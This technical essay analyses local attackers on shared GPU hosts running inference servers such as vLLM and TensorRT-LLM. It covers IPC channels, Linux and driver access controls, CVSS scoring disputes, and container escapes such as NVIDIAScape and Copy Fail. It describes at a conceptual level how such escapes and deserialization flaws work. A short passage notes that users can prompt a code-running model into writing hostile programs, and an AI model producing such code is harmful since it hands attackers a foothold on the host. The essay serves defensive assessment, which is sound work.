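# Local attackers on AI inference servers and the limits of access controls

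## How an inference server runs on a shared GPU host

An inference server, such as vLLM, TensorRT-LLM or Triton, is a program that loads a trained model and uses it to answer requests. It runs on a host, which is a physical machine with processors, memory, an operating system and one or more GPUs, the chips that do the model's arithmetic. A local attacker can run code on the host or use its files and internal channels, while a remote attacker can only send requests to the server over a network. The local attacker may be another customer of the same machine, an employee with a maintenance account, or an intruder who has taken over an unrelated program. Operators defend against local attackers mainly with access controls, which are rules, enforced by software or hardware, that determine who may use each resource. How well these rules protect a prompt or a model depends on where the server keeps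 that data and which other programs can reach it.

### One server, several processes

A process is a running program with its own memory, which other processes ordinarily cannot read. vLLM, an open-source inference server, runs as several processes. According to vLLM's *Architecture Overview*, an API server process receives and prepares requests, an engine core process decides which requests to compute next, and one worker process per GPU holds the weights and runs the model. A machine with four GPUs therefore runs six processes for a single model. A machine with eight GPUs and four copies of the model, each spread over two GPUs, runs seventeen. On a single GPU, the worker shares a process with the engine core, according to Cohere's *Shared Memory IPC Caching* (2025).

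The work is split between processes for speed. According to the vLLM developers, one GPU step for a model of 8 billion parameters can take as little as 5 milliseconds on an H100, a data-centre GPU from NVIDIA. If the same process also had to read incoming text and stream answers between steps, the GPU would be idle much of the time. Separate processes let the two kinds of work overlap. LightLLM and the engine described in AMD's *ATOM architecture guide* are also split into processes, which exchange messages through ZeroMQ, the same messaging library that vLLM uses.

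Processes with private memory have to pass each other everything they share through inter-process communication (IPC), and user data leaves private memory at each IPC channel.

### The path of one request

A model's weights, the numbers produced by training, are stored as files on disk. When the server starts, before any request arrives, its workers read the weights into host memory and copy them into GPU memory, where they stay until the server stops. Linux usually keeps recently read file contents in spare host memory, so a second copy may remain there. A large model needs many GPUs. In vLLM's example, a model with 405 billion parameters takes up about 810 GB and is split across sixteen H100s, with roughly 50 GB on each. Each worker then holds only part of the model, while the files on disk contain all of it. After loading the weights, each worker does a trial run to measure how much GPU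 memory remains, and reserves space there for the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for tokens already processed. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* traces this start-up and the steps that follow through the server's code as of August 2025.

A prompt reaches the API server over HTTP. Any network encryption ends at this server or at a proxy in front of it, so the prompt is in host memory as plaintext. The API server splits the prompt into tokens, which are word fragments represented as integers, and sends them to the engine core through a ZeroMQ socket. Anyone with the model's tokenizer, which is a public file for open models, can turn the tokens back into text.

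The request joins a queue in the engine core. The scheduler picks which requests advance in the next step and assigns them blocks of KV cache, each holding up to 16 tokens by default. When there are several workers, the engine core sends them work through shared memory, a region of host memory that more than one process can open. In vLLM's source code, this region is a ring of ten 24 MiB slots, and larger messages go through a local socket. vLLM encodes the messages with Python's pickle format, which lets a sender include code that runs when the message is decoded.

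Each worker copies the token numbers from host memory to its GPU and runs them through the model's layers. The first pass, called prefill, processes the prompt and produces one new token, though a very long prompt may take several passes. Each later pass, called decode, normally adds one more token. During these passes, the worker fills the KV cache blocks in GPU memory. It sends the new tokens through a second queue to the engine core, which passes them to the API server. The API server converts them to text and streams it to the user.

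The worker joins the requests of many users into one long sequence and uses masks in the computation to keep each user's tokens apart. Separation between users of the same server therefore depends on the server's own bookkeeping, and the operating system plays no part in it. When a request ends, the engine core returns its KV cache blocks to a pool of free blocks, but their contents remain until a later request overwrites them, so traces of a prompt can stay in GPU memory after its user has received the answer. A new prompt with the same beginning can reuse these blocks, and vLLM turns this reuse on by default because it saves computation.

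Images put more load on the channels. The largest image that one of Cohere's models accepts is about 9 MB, and a request may carry several. Cohere contributed an optional cache to vLLM for them. The API server writes each image to shared memory once, and all workers read it from there. On four A100 GPUs, the cache raised prefill throughput by 11.5% for new requests and 69.9% for repeated ones. These gains give operators a good reason to enable the cache, which moves user data out of private memory.

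These channels also have names and addresses on the host. In a Chinese forum thread about a stalled start-up, *Vllm启动时,日志卡在nccl相关部分,不继续往下*, the log shows the workers' local socket as a file under /tmp and the ring buffer as a named segment of shared memory. In another thread, *Vllm sockets usecase (criu, k8s, checkpointing)*, a user started a model of only 0.6 billion parameters and listed its listening sockets. The engine core process had fourteen in addition to the public port. Thirteen listened on an address internal to the machine, and one listened on every network interface. A reply traced them to torch.distributed, the part of the PyTorch library that coordinates processes. One listing from one machine is weak evidence about vLLM in general, but it shows that a server can have many listening sockets besides the single web address its users see.

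### What separates one program from another

Linux gives every process a user identity and every file an owner and a set of permissions. When a process opens a file, the kernel, the core of the operating system, checks the process's identity against the file's owner and permissions. The kernel also keeps the memory of different processes separate. The root user is exempt from nearly all of these checks. Processes that run under the same identity have little protection from one another. vLLM's *Security* page warns that one such process may be able to read another's environment variables, where operators often put passwords and access keys.

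File permissions do not protect the contents of GPU memory, so the GPU driver controls access to it. The driver is privileged software, running partly inside the kernel, through which every program on the host uses the GPU. gVisor's *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), a design document for a sandbox that runs containers, describes how programs communicate with the driver. A program opens special files, including /dev/nvidiactl and one numbered file for each GPU, and sends commands through them. Most data instead passes through memory that the driver makes visible to the program. By default, the driver stops one client from using objects that another client created.

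The device files also have permissions, but NVIDIA's *Frequently Asked Questions* for an old edition of the driver gives their default mode as 0666, which lets every user on the machine read and write them. A forum post, *Devices permission reset*, lists the same mode on a machine with three GPUs, where it returned after a reboot even though the user had tried to restrict the files to root. Wherever these defaults hold, any account on the host can send commands to the driver and may be able to exploit its flaws. In 2023, the gVisor project observed that NVIDIA was publishing driver vulnerabilities in batches every three to four months.

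Operators use containers to isolate groups of processes more strongly. A container is a group of processes with a restricted view of the host. It has its own file tree, process list and often network addresses, but it still uses the host's kernel. To run a model in a container, the operator must also give it access to the GPU, usually with NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which places the device files and driver libraries inside. Two containers on a GPU host therefore share both the kernel and the driver, and a serious flaw in either can break the isolation between them.

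A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and a program called the hypervisor isolates it from the host and from other virtual machines. An attacker who takes over the virtual machine's kernel must still get past the hypervisor. Docker's *Enable NVIDIA GPU passthrough* describes VFIO, a Linux feature that assigns the physical GPU to the virtual machine in place of the host's driver, so that software inside the virtual machine operates the hardware directly. Nothing else can use that GPU, so the operator gets better isolation but can no longer share the most expensive part of the machine.

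### Why operators share hosts at all

Sharing a GPU is worthwhile because many models do not keep one busy. *SUN* (2026) points out that when each model has its own GPUs, those of less popular models stay underused while requests for popular ones wait in line. Even a GPU that is running decode has spare compute, because reading weights and cache from memory limits its speed. Demand also fluctuates quickly. *WarmServe* (2025) cites production traffic in which requests surged fivefold within two seconds, and an operator who reserves hardware for such peaks pays for idle hardware in between. *Energy-Aware Scheduling for Serverless LLM Serving on Shared GPUs* (2026) finds that recent serverless services, where customers pay only while their model runs, still give each model a fixed, exclusive allocation sized for the heaviest load.

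The obvious solution is to put several models on one machine or one GPU. *RouterWise* (2026) shares a single GPU and caps the fraction of its computing power that each model may use. The survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) reports results for SLINFER, a system by Xu and colleagues for small and medium-sized models that receive few requests. Sharing alone raised its serving capacity by 47% to 62%, and sharing combined with use of the host's CPUs raised it by 86% to 154%. These gains are for the workload that suits sharing best. The case is weaker for large or busy models because models on one GPU divide its memory, which *WarmServe* notes severely limits the KV cache left to each.

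Models that share a GPU are typically small. A model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters takes 16 GB, a fifth of the memory of an 80 GB GPU. Sharing saves the same amount whether the models belong to one company or several, but with several, the operator has put companies that have no reason to trust each other on the same GPU. A very large model more often has its GPUs to itself, but its host still runs other software and has administrators.

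### What an attacker can take or damage

An attacker can copy three of the assets on such a host: the weights, the prompts and their outputs, and the server's credentials, such as access keys for cloud storage. These differ greatly in size. A model with one trillion 8-bit parameters takes about 1 TB, which would barely fit in the memory of thirteen 80 GB GPUs. Prompts are much smaller. *Dual-Pool Token-Budget Routing for Cost-Efficient and Reliable LLM Serving* (2026) finds that 80% of requests in a dataset from Microsoft's Azure cloud fit into 2,000 tokens and 95% into 8,000. At about four characters per token, 2,000 tokens of English text are about 8 KB.

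The KV cache for the same text is far larger. For each layer of the model, Gordic gives the size of a block as

2 × 16 tokens × number of key/value heads × head size × bytes per number,

where the 2 stands for the two kinds of stored result, keys and values. Take a model with 80 layers, 8 such heads of size 128, and 2 bytes per number. A block then needs 65,536 bytes in each layer and about 5.2 MB in all, and a prompt of 2,000 tokens fills 125 blocks, or 655 MB. An attacker who wants to know what a user wrote will do better to look for the text or the tokens in host memory.

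Dividing each size by a transfer rate gives the time needed to transfer it. The slow rate below represents a faint leak, and the fast rate is a little less than a 10-gigabit network link can carry.

| Asset | Size | Time at 1 KB per second | Time at 1 GB per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access key | about 100 bytes | 0.1 seconds | under a microsecond |
| Prompt of 2,000 tokens | 8 KB | 8 seconds | 8 microseconds |
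| Large image | 9 MB | 2.5 hours | 9 milliseconds |
| KV cache of that prompt | 655 MB | 7.6 days | 0.7 seconds |
| Weights, 8 billion parameters at 16 bits | 16 GB | 6 months | 16 seconds |
| Weights, 1 trillion parameters at 8 bits | 1 TB | 32 years | 17 minutes |

A leak that is too slow for stealing a model's weights can still expose prompts, because prompts are much smaller. For the same reason, a limit on outgoing traffic can delay the theft of a large model by weeks but does not protect prompts. A slow leak can also expose credentials. A hundred-byte key may give access to the storage from which the server downloads its model, and an attacker who has that key can download the full terabyte from there without accessing the GPU host again.

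The remaining two assets are the integrity of the answers and the availability of the service, and size hardly matters for either. vLLM's documentation describes a command that replaces the model's weights and another that pauses all generation. It also warns that the server loads the contents of its cache directories without checking them cryptographically, and that some of the file formats there can contain executable code. An attacker who can write one file to one of these directories may be able to change the answers every user receives or stop the service.

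## Listing who has local access

An assessment of a shared host begins with a list of everyone who can run code on it. Each starts with different permissions and so has different barriers left to get past. Vulnerability reports are only a rough guide to who belongs on the list, because they label many flaws in inference servers "local". Most local attackers are never near the machine, though the label suggests they have to sit at it.

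### What "local" means in a vulnerability report

The label comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. FIRST, the US non-profit organisation that owns the system, distinguishes four attack vectors in version 3.1, according to how an attacker reaches the flaw:

- Network: the vulnerable program accepts network connections, and an attacker can reach it from beyond the nearby network, possibly from anywhere on the internet. An attacker who must first be inside a company's intranet still counts as a network attacker.
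- Adjacent: the program accepts network connections, but the attack works only from a nearby or restricted network, such as the same Wi-Fi network, IP subnet or administrative network.
- Local: the program is not bound to the network stack, the part of the operating system that handles connections, and the attacker works through the ability to read, write or execute on the machine.
- Physical: the attacker must touch or manipulate the hardware, for example to recover disk encryption keys from the memory of a machine they have just restarted.

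According to the *CVSS v3.1 Base Score Calculator*, a local attacker may use the machine's keyboard and console or log in remotely over SSH, the standard protocol for remote command lines. The local vector also includes attackers who never log in and instead trick a user into opening a malicious file. In an example from FIRST's *User Guide* (2019), a browser downloads a malicious document and an office program then opens it. The flaw is in the office program, so it counts as local even if the attacker is on another continent. By the same rule, a flaw in how an inference server reads a downloaded model file is local. NVIDIA scored a flaw in TensorRT-LLM's weight-loading code as local, according to the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-24233*, but an operator who loads models from public websites should not assume that only people with accounts on the host could exploit it.

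Some of the confusion comes from an older version of CVSS, which used the label "local" for both physical access and a shell account (an account that can run commands). CERT/CC's *Attack Vector* reproduces that definition. Version 3 made physical access a separate vector.

CVSS vectors describe flaws, so an assessor has to describe the attackers separately. An attacker who can run code on the host has local access, wherever they are. They can exploit flaws with the local vector and also connect to services that listen on the host, such as those behind the thirteen sockets that one vLLM user found on an internal address. These sockets fit the CVSS definitions poorly. On a strict reading, the local vector doesn't apply because the process behind them is bound to the network stack, yet only someone with local access can reach that process.

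Local access can also make a stolen secret more useful. FIRST's guide compares two flaws that reveal the root password. If a web server reveals it to a remote attacker, the flaw scores 7.5, because the analyst does not know whether the attacker has anywhere to use the password. If the operating system reveals it to a user who is already logged in, the flaw scores 7.8, because that user can log out and log back in as root.

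### An example host

For example, a company might own a host with eight GPUs and use six of them to serve its own language model. It rents the seventh to a customer, who runs their own software in a container. Two users share the eighth through notebooks, which are web pages for writing and running code. Each of these two users has an ordinary account on the host and can open a shell.

The company also runs a container where its model can execute code it has written, for instance to analyse a user's spreadsheet. This container has no GPU because all eight are taken. A small program called a telemetry exporter reads temperature, memory use and other figures from the GPUs and sends them to a monitoring system. Two administrators maintain the host remotely and can become root. One technician can open the rack but has no account.

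If the server is vLLM and runs one copy of the model across the six GPUs, it consists of eight processes: an API server, an engine core and six workers. They all run under the server account, a user account that nobody else is supposed to use. Seven other people or programs can run code on this host without attacking anything: the customer, the two notebook users, the container for model-written code, the exporter and the two administrators. The people on this list can all do so remotely.

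### What each attacker starts with

In the following table, the attacker wants the weights of the company's model or the prompts users send to it. The example host has no customer in a virtual machine, but the table includes one because the company could move its customer there.

| Attacker | Already permitted | Must still break |
|---|---|---|
| Customer in a container | Run any program in the container and send commands to the GPU driver | The container's isolation, through the shared kernel, the driver or a configuration mistake |
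| Customer in a virtual machine | Control their own kernel and any GPU assigned to it | The hypervisor or the isolation of the hardware |
| Notebook user with a shell | Run programs on the host, read files open to their account and use one GPU | File permissions or the kernel's separation of processes |
| Compromised dependency inside the server | Read weights, prompts and credentials as the server does | Nothing |
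| Telemetry exporter | Read figures from all eight GPUs | Nothing if it runs as root, otherwise the same barriers as a notebook user |
| Container for model-written code | Run whatever code the model writes | The container's isolation, mainly through the shared kernel |
| Administrator | Become root and read every file and process | Nothing, unless hardware encrypts the server's memory |
| Technician at the rack | Open, restart and rewire the machine | Disk encryption, start-up protections or an account's password |
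| Remote attacker who has gained code execution | Do whatever the program they took over may do | The same barriers as that program |

A notebook user has fewer barriers to get past than the customer in the container, though the customer seems the most obvious threat, as an outsider with full control of their software. The container hides the host's file tree and process list from the customer, but a notebook user can see both, and only ordinary Linux permissions keep this user from the server's data. If the company has left the weight files readable by every account, the user can copy them without any attack. If the driver's old default permissions still apply to the device files, both notebook users can also send commands to the driver for all eight GPUs, including the six that run the company's model.

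A customer in a virtual machine has more power over their own system than a customer in a container, because they control its kernel, but they have less contact with the host. FIRST's guide treats the virtual machine and the host as two security authorities, each with its own rules about who may use what, and an attacker has to get from one to the other.

Access controls do not protect against a compromised dependency. An inference server written in Python loads many third-party packages, and a malicious release of any of them runs inside the server's own processes. The kernel lets this code open the weight files because it runs under the server's account, and controls based on user accounts cannot distinguish it from the server's own code. An operator has to stop this attacker by checking the software that goes into the server or by limiting where the server can send data.

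The telemetry exporter is easy to overlook because it does so little. But it needs figures from all eight GPUs, and an operator may run it as root just to make them all available. Anyone who takes over an exporter running as root, for instance through a malicious update, has the same power as an administrator. The exporter's place on the list therefore depends on whether the operator runs it as root, which the assessor has to check.

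The company deliberately gives local access to programs whose actions it does not know in advance when it runs model-written code in a container. The model writes the code, but users influence it through their prompts. A user who persuades the model to write a hostile program has gone from sending network requests to running code on the host, without exploiting any flaw in the server. After the incidents of 2026, AI agents that run code belong on the list of attackers even when no person behind them means harm. Unlike the customer's container, this container has no GPU, so the company can leave out the driver's device files, and hostile code inside then has no direct way to exploit the driver.

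An administrator has every permission the operating system can grant but may never see the machine, while the technician has no permissions but can remove a disk or attach a device. The operating system's rules do not stop either of them, because root is exempt from most of these rules and they do not apply to a disk in another computer.

A remote attacker gains local access once they can run code on the host, and their permissions depend on the program they have taken over. Someone who breaks into a notebook with a stolen password has that notebook user's permissions. Someone who exploits a flaw in the server's public web interface may get the server account's permissions without needing a second exploit. An operator therefore has to assess local attacks even if they trust everyone with an account on the host.

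### Scoring one flaw as local and as network

CVSS turns the attack vector into a number, and a recent flaw in TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's inference server, shows how much difference it makes. NVIDIA published the flaw on 14 July 2026 as CVE-2026-47472, its number in the CVE list, a public catalogue of software flaws. According to the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-47472* (2026), an attacker with "local same-user access" could make the server's IPC layer deserialize data, which might let the attacker run code.

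NVIDIA rated the attack as local and of low complexity. The attacker needs low privileges, meaning those of an ordinary user, and no help from another person. The scope is unchanged, which means that the damage stays under the same security authority as the flaw. NVIDIA rated the impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability as high. FIRST assigns a constant to each of these ratings, and the calculation for an unchanged scope has four steps:

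Impact sub-score = 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) = 0.915

Impact = 6.42 × 0.915 = 5.873

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.55 (local) × 0.77 (low complexity) × 0.62 (low privileges) × 0.85 (no user interaction) = 1.835

Score = 5.873 + 1.835 = 7.708, rounded up to 7.8

If only the vector changes to network, 0.85 replaces 0.55. Exploitability rises to 2.835, the sum to 8.708 and the score to 8.8. The same calculation gives a score for each of the four vectors:

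| Attack vector | Constant | Exploitability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 0.20 | 0.667 | 6.6 |
| Local | 0.55 | 1.835 | 7.8 |
| Adjacent | 0.62 | 2.068 | 8.0 |
| Network | 0.85 | 2.835 | 8.8 |

FIRST justifies the higher constants by assuming that more people can exploit a flaw across a network than can exploit one that requires physical access. This assumption is reasonable for an office computer but weaker for shared GPU hosts, because a cloud provider that accepts any paying customer has in effect opened local access to the public. If the company in the example accepts requests to its model only from its own staff, the customer and the notebook users could be a greater worry than anyone on the network.

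The 7.8 score may also be too high, because FIRST's rules tell analysts to count only what the attacker gains from the flaw. A same-user attacker on the example host already runs code under the server account, so they can read the weight files and perhaps the access keys without using the flaw. The flaw may still help if, for example, the operator has restricted one of the server's processes more tightly than another or has blocked processes from reading each other's memory. Without such restrictions, the attacker gains little, and three high impact ratings seem too severe.

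Everyone else on the list can use CVE-2026-47472 only in a later stage of an attack. A notebook user must first get into the server account, and the customer must do that and also get out of the container. FIRST's guide explains how to score such combinations, using an example of a local flaw that has the same ratings as CVE-2026-47472. FIRST combines it with a remote flaw that lets an outsider run code with little impact, provided a user on the machine makes a mistake. The combination takes its exploitability from the remote flaw and its impact from the local one. By the formula, the remote flaw scores 6.3 alone, the local flaw 7.8, and the two together 8.8. An operator who postpones fixing local flaws because outsiders cannot reach them is assuming that there is no remote flaw to get them in.

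### NVIDIA and NIST disagree about two flaws

Only NVIDIA has scored CVE-2026-47472. NIST, the US standards institute that runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), used to score every flaw itself. In April, NIST (2026) announced that it would no longer routinely do so when the organisation reporting a flaw had already scored it, because reports of new flaws had increased by 263% between 2020 and 2025. NVD's *CVE-2026-47472 Detail* (2026) therefore lists no assessment by NIST.

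NIST did score two other TensorRT-LLM flaws, which NVIDIA had published on 20 May 2026, and its scores are far from NVIDIA's. One of the flaws, CVE-2025-33255, is in a server that uses MPI, a standard way for processes on one or several machines to exchange messages. The other, CVE-2026-24142, is in the way TensorRT-LLM decodes serialized handles, which are references that processes pass to one another. Corgea, a security company, reported the disagreement, and copies of the NVD's records confirm it. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-33255 (GCVE-0-2025-33255)* (2026) and GCVE (2026) list both sets of ratings for the two flaws:

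| Rating | NVIDIA, CVE-2025-33255 | NVIDIA, CVE-2026-24142 | NIST, both flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Local | Local | Network |
| Attack complexity | High | Low | Low |
| Privileges required | High | Low | None |
| Scope | Changed | Changed | Unchanged |
| Impact (all three kinds) | High | Low | High |
| Score | 7.5 | 6.3 | 9.8 |

The attack vector explains only part of the gap. Changing only the vector in NVIDIA's ratings to network raises the MPI flaw's score from 7.5 to 8.0 and the handle flaw's from 6.3 to 7.4. The rest of the gap comes mostly from the ratings for privileges, complexity and impact. For the MPI flaw, NVIDIA assumes the attacker already has something like administrative control of the vulnerable program, while NIST assumes the attacker has no account.

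The disagreement matters because other databases copy one score or the other. For the handle flaw, *CVE-2026-24142* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, shows 6.3 ("medium"), while Sonatype's *CVE-2026-24142* (2026) shows 9.8 ("critical"). An operator who repairs critical flaws within days and medium ones within months will have a different deadline for this flaw depending on which database their scanner uses.

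NIST's scores may reflect missing information more than knowledge of an attack across a network. According to NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, its analysts assume the worst case when a vendor leaves out details. NVIDIA described each of the two May flaws in two sentences without mentioning where the attacker has to be, but specified same-user access for the July flaw. For a different NVIDIA flaw, NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for NVIDIA Corporation as of 07/17/2026* (2026) records that an analyst changed the vector from adjacent to network for lack of information. Missing information is therefore a likely but unproven explanation for the two scores of 9.8.

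NVIDIA's local labels also deserve some doubt. The CVE Program's *CVE-2026-24271* describes a flaw in TensorRT-LLM's OpenAI-compatible interface that lets an attacker use up GPU resources without limit. NVIDIA scored the flaw as local, but applications normally use such an interface over a network, so the label is correct only if the operator has kept the interface closed to other machines. NVIDIA may be scoring the deployment it recommends, but many operators will have a different one.

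Each score therefore depends on an assumption about deployment. NVIDIA's scores fit a server whose internal channels carry data only from processes on the same machine, started by people the operator trusts. NIST's fit a server that decodes internal messages from anyone who can send it a network packet. Corgea argues that whether an attacker needs local access depends on who can influence the data that reaches the decoder. An assessor has to establish who that is. On a laboratory machine with a single user, an attacker may need local access. On a shared cluster, the data may come from a customer's job, a notebook or a container that an attacker has taken over. Corgea bases its argument on the published fixes to the code and on common types of deployment, and does not demonstrate an attack on a working cluster.

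There is little sign that anyone has used these flaws. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of either May flaw or of the July one, but it made these entries within about a day of publication, which left hardly any time for attacks. A later estimate in CIRCL's record, from 11 June, gave a 0.055% chance that someone would exploit the MPI flaw within the next 30 days. Such estimates cover all users of a product together, and a company that rents a GPU to a stranger may be at more risk than most.

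FIRST expects operators to adjust published scores to their own systems. In one of its examples, a database flaw drops from 6.4 to 5.4 because the database is on a secure network that cannot be reached from the internet. On the example host, the assessor would find out which accounts and containers can send data to the MPI server. Suppose a notebook user can do this from an ordinary account and could take over the server that way. The vector is then local, complexity and required privileges are low, the scope is unchanged and the impact is high, so the score is 7.8. If the customer's container can also reach the MPI server over the host's internal network, the customer can attack it without first escaping from the container, and labeling the flaw local would hide the most important fact about it. If only the server account can reach the MPI server, the customer and the notebook users cannot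 use the flaw to break in, and repairing it is less urgent than the published 9.8 suggests.

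## Choosing a boundary between tenants on one host

On the example host, only a container separates the customer on the seventh GPU from the company's model. The company could keep the container, add a layer that intercepts the container's requests to the kernel, move the customer into a virtual machine, or give the customer a separate host. These options differ in which code must work correctly to contain the customer, and in how much of the host a program must reach to use a GPU.

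| Boundary | What enforces it | What a GPU program reaches | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel, the GPU driver and the software that sets up containers | The shared kernel and the host's GPU driver | Constant patching |
| Container with gVisor | gVisor's own kernel, the part of the host's kernel it uses, and the GPU driver | The driver commands that gVisor lets through | Slower system calls, and only some driver versions work |
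| Virtual machine with its own GPU | The hypervisor, the host code that handles the machine's traffic, and hardware that confines the GPU | The GPU itself | A whole GPU, reserved memory and a second operating system to maintain |
| Separate host | The network and any shared services, such as storage | Nothing on the company's host | Another machine |

### What restricts a container

A program asks the kernel for almost everything through system calls, for example to open a file or send data. HackerNoon's *Kubernetes Security Starts With the Syscall* counts roughly 450 of them in recent kernels and estimates that a typical service in a container uses fewer than 50. The rest are of no use to the service, but an attacker may find a flaw behind any of them. Linux has several mechanisms for restricting what a container can do:

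- Namespaces give a group of processes its own view of a resource. Programs in a separate process namespace see only each other. There are also namespaces for mounted files, for network interfaces and for IPC, which includes shared memory.
- Capabilities divide root's power into about forty permissions. CAP_NET_ADMIN, for example, lets a process configure the network. Docker and similar container engines, the programs that start and manage containers, withhold most capabilities by default.
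- System-call filters, known in Linux as seccomp, reject calls that the operator has not allowed.
- User namespaces translate identities, so that root inside the container is an ordinary user outside it.

The defaults have stopped real attacks. HackerNoon describes a 2022 kernel flaw, CVE-2022-0492, that let a process in a container create a new user namespace and then make the kernel run a program as root on the host. Docker's default filter and AppArmor, a part of Linux that enforces extra rules for each program, each blocked the attack. The flaw also shows a drawback of user namespaces. An ordinary process has extra capabilities inside a namespace it creates, and these let it reach kernel code that Linux otherwise reserves for root. An operator can avoid this by starting containers in user namespaces but preventing the programs inside from creating more.

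These mechanisms do little to protect the GPU driver. To let a container use a GPU, the operator has to allow the system call that carries commands to the driver. A filter can inspect the call and its numeric arguments, but most of a command's content lies in memory the filter cannot read. It therefore can't reliably distinguish a harmless command from one that exploits a flaw.

### Settings that remove the restrictions

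Some container settings let a tenant reach the host without exploiting any flaw, so an assessor should look for them first. Privileged mode, the most drastic, grants every capability, turns off the default filter and exposes the host's devices, including all eight GPUs and the disks. If the company had started the customer's container this way, perhaps to get some hardware working, the customer could mount the host's disk and copy the weights.

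Operators of inference servers have a reason to share the host's IPC namespace. Docker limits a container to 64 MB of shared memory by default, while vLLM's ring of ten 24 MiB slots needs 240 MiB. vLLM's Docker instructions offer two solutions: raising the limit or using the host's IPC namespace. In the host's namespace, the server's shared memory sits alongside that of every other program there, and only file permissions protect the prompts in it. Raising the limit avoids this problem.

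A container in the host's process namespace can see every process on the host. Operators sometimes choose this setting for monitoring tools, which can then match GPU use to a program's name. If such a tool also runs under the same account as the inference server, it may be able to read the access keys in the server's environment variables.

Of these settings, access to the container engine's socket is the easiest to underestimate, because the socket looks like an ordinary file. The engine normally runs as root and accepts commands through this socket, so a program that can write to the socket can start a privileged container with the host's disk mounted inside. Mounting the socket as read-only does not prevent this, because the setting protects the file but does not block commands sent through it.

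### NVIDIAScape, an escape during setup

A container without any of these settings can still fail as a boundary because of the software that prepares it. When an operator starts a container with a GPU, NVIDIA's Container Toolkit runs small programs called hooks as root on the host to make the driver available inside the container. SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Toolkit Flaw Exposes AI Cloud Services to Hacking* reports that researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, took over one of these hooks at the Pwn2Own hacking competition in Berlin in May 2025. NVIDIA published the flaw on 15 July as CVE-2025-23266.

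Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* traces the flaw to environment variables. A container image, the package of files from which a container starts, can set these variables for its own programs. The hook received them too, although it ran outside the container. One Linux variable makes a program load an additional library as it starts. The hook's working directory held the container's files, so an attacker could put a hostile library in an image, point the variable to it, and have the hook run the library's code as root on the host.

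Correct permissions inside the container did not help, because the hostile code never ran there. The company could have given the customer's programs an unprivileged account, withheld every capability and filtered their system calls. None of these restrictions would have applied to the hook, which ran as root on the host before the customer's first program started.

GitLab's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) lists a CVSS score of 9.0, with an adjacent attack vector, low privileges required, and a changed scope because the damage passes from the container to the host. Changing the vector to local lowers the score only to 8.8. Wiz points out that a host can be at risk even if it isn't reachable from the internet, because someone only has to start a hostile image on it. An attacker could arrange that by tampering with the store from which developers download their images.

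The flaw affects the Container Toolkit up to version 1.17.7 and is fixed in 1.17.8. Before 1.17.5, the toolkit was vulnerable only in CDI mode, one of its ways of describing devices to a container. Sources disagree about which release of the GPU Operator, an NVIDIA package that installs the toolkit across a cluster, fixes the flaw. NVIDIA's record in the GCVE database lists versions up to 25.3.0 as affected, and both The Hacker News (2025) and ADGM, Abu Dhabi's financial centre, give 25.3.1 as the fixed version. Wiz lists 25.3.1 as affected, and GitLab gives 25.3.2 as the first fixed version. Administrators can resolve the question by checking that the installed toolkit is 1.17.8 or later. Those who cannot upgrade immediately can disable the hook.

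The Hacker News reported Wiz's estimate that the flaw affected 37% of cloud environments. Çıtak (2025) calls these environments "susceptible" and includes those of major cloud providers. Neither source defines "environment", but it presumably means the cloud account or organisation of a company whose systems Wiz can examine. If so, one vulnerable machine might be enough to count an environment with thousands of sound ones as affected. A vulnerable toolkit is also much less dangerous where the operator runs only images it built itself. The 37% figure therefore measures how widely the faulty software was installed, and the share of GPU hosts that a stranger could have taken over was probably much smaller.

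The toolkit has had similar flaws before and since. Wiz had reported another escape through it, CVE-2024-0132, the year before, and Wiz's *CVE-2025-23267* describes a flaw rated 8.5 in a different hook, which followed file links planted in an image. Container software outside NVIDIA has the same weakness. In 2019, a flaw in runc, the program that starts most Linux containers, let a root process in a container overwrite runc itself on the host. AWS (2025) distributed another runc fix across its container services in November 2025. Wiz concludes that operators should separate tenants with at least one strong barrier in addition to containers, such as a virtual machine.

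### Kernel flaws that reach the host from a container

Setup code runs for a moment, but a tenant in a container can attack the shared kernel for as long as the container runs. Researchers found several ways to do so in 2026:

| Flaw | Kernel code at fault | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) | Sockets through which programs use the kernel's encryption | Permission to open such a socket |
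| Dirty Frag (CVE-2026-43284 and CVE-2026-43500) | Modules including those that encrypt network traffic | Permission to create certain sockets, or to create user and network namespaces |
| Fragnesia (CVE-2026-46300) | A related networking module | A kernel that includes the module |
| CVE-2026-72018 | Mainframe networking code that now also runs on ordinary machines | CAP_NET_ADMIN for the whole system |

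Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw, shows why a shared kernel matters. E2B, a company that runs untrusted code for its customers, explains that an ordinary process could use the flaw to write four bytes into the page cache, the spare memory where Linux keeps recently read files. By changing the cached copy of a program that runs with root's permissions, the attacker could become root. All containers on a host share one page cache, so a change made from one container can affect the others. The file on disk stays the same, so an investigator who examines the disk finds nothing wrong.

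The page cache may also hold the company's weights. If the company had mounted its model directory read-only in a tenant's container, the tenant could probably still have used Copy Fail to alter the cached weights, since the flaw bypasses the read-only restriction. The server might then have loaded the altered weights the next time it started.

E2B sells microVMs, which are small virtual machines with few devices, so it has an interest in making containers look dangerous. AWS's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) is more reserved, saying only that a local user with an account could potentially gain privileges. But the claim that Copy Fail crosses between containers follows from how Linux caches files, so it does not depend on trusting E2B.

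The other flaws depend more on configuration. AWS's *"Dirty Frag" and other issues in Amazon Linux kernels* (2026) lists the permissions that expose a system to Dirty Frag, and an operator can withhold some of them from containers. Amazon Linux was not vulnerable to the published Fragnesia attack because it does not include the module the attack uses, according to AWS's *"Fragnesia" Local Privilege Escalation report* (2026). For Copy Fail, E2B advises operators to use a system-call filter to block the sockets it exploits, even after patching, because hardly any legitimate program uses them.

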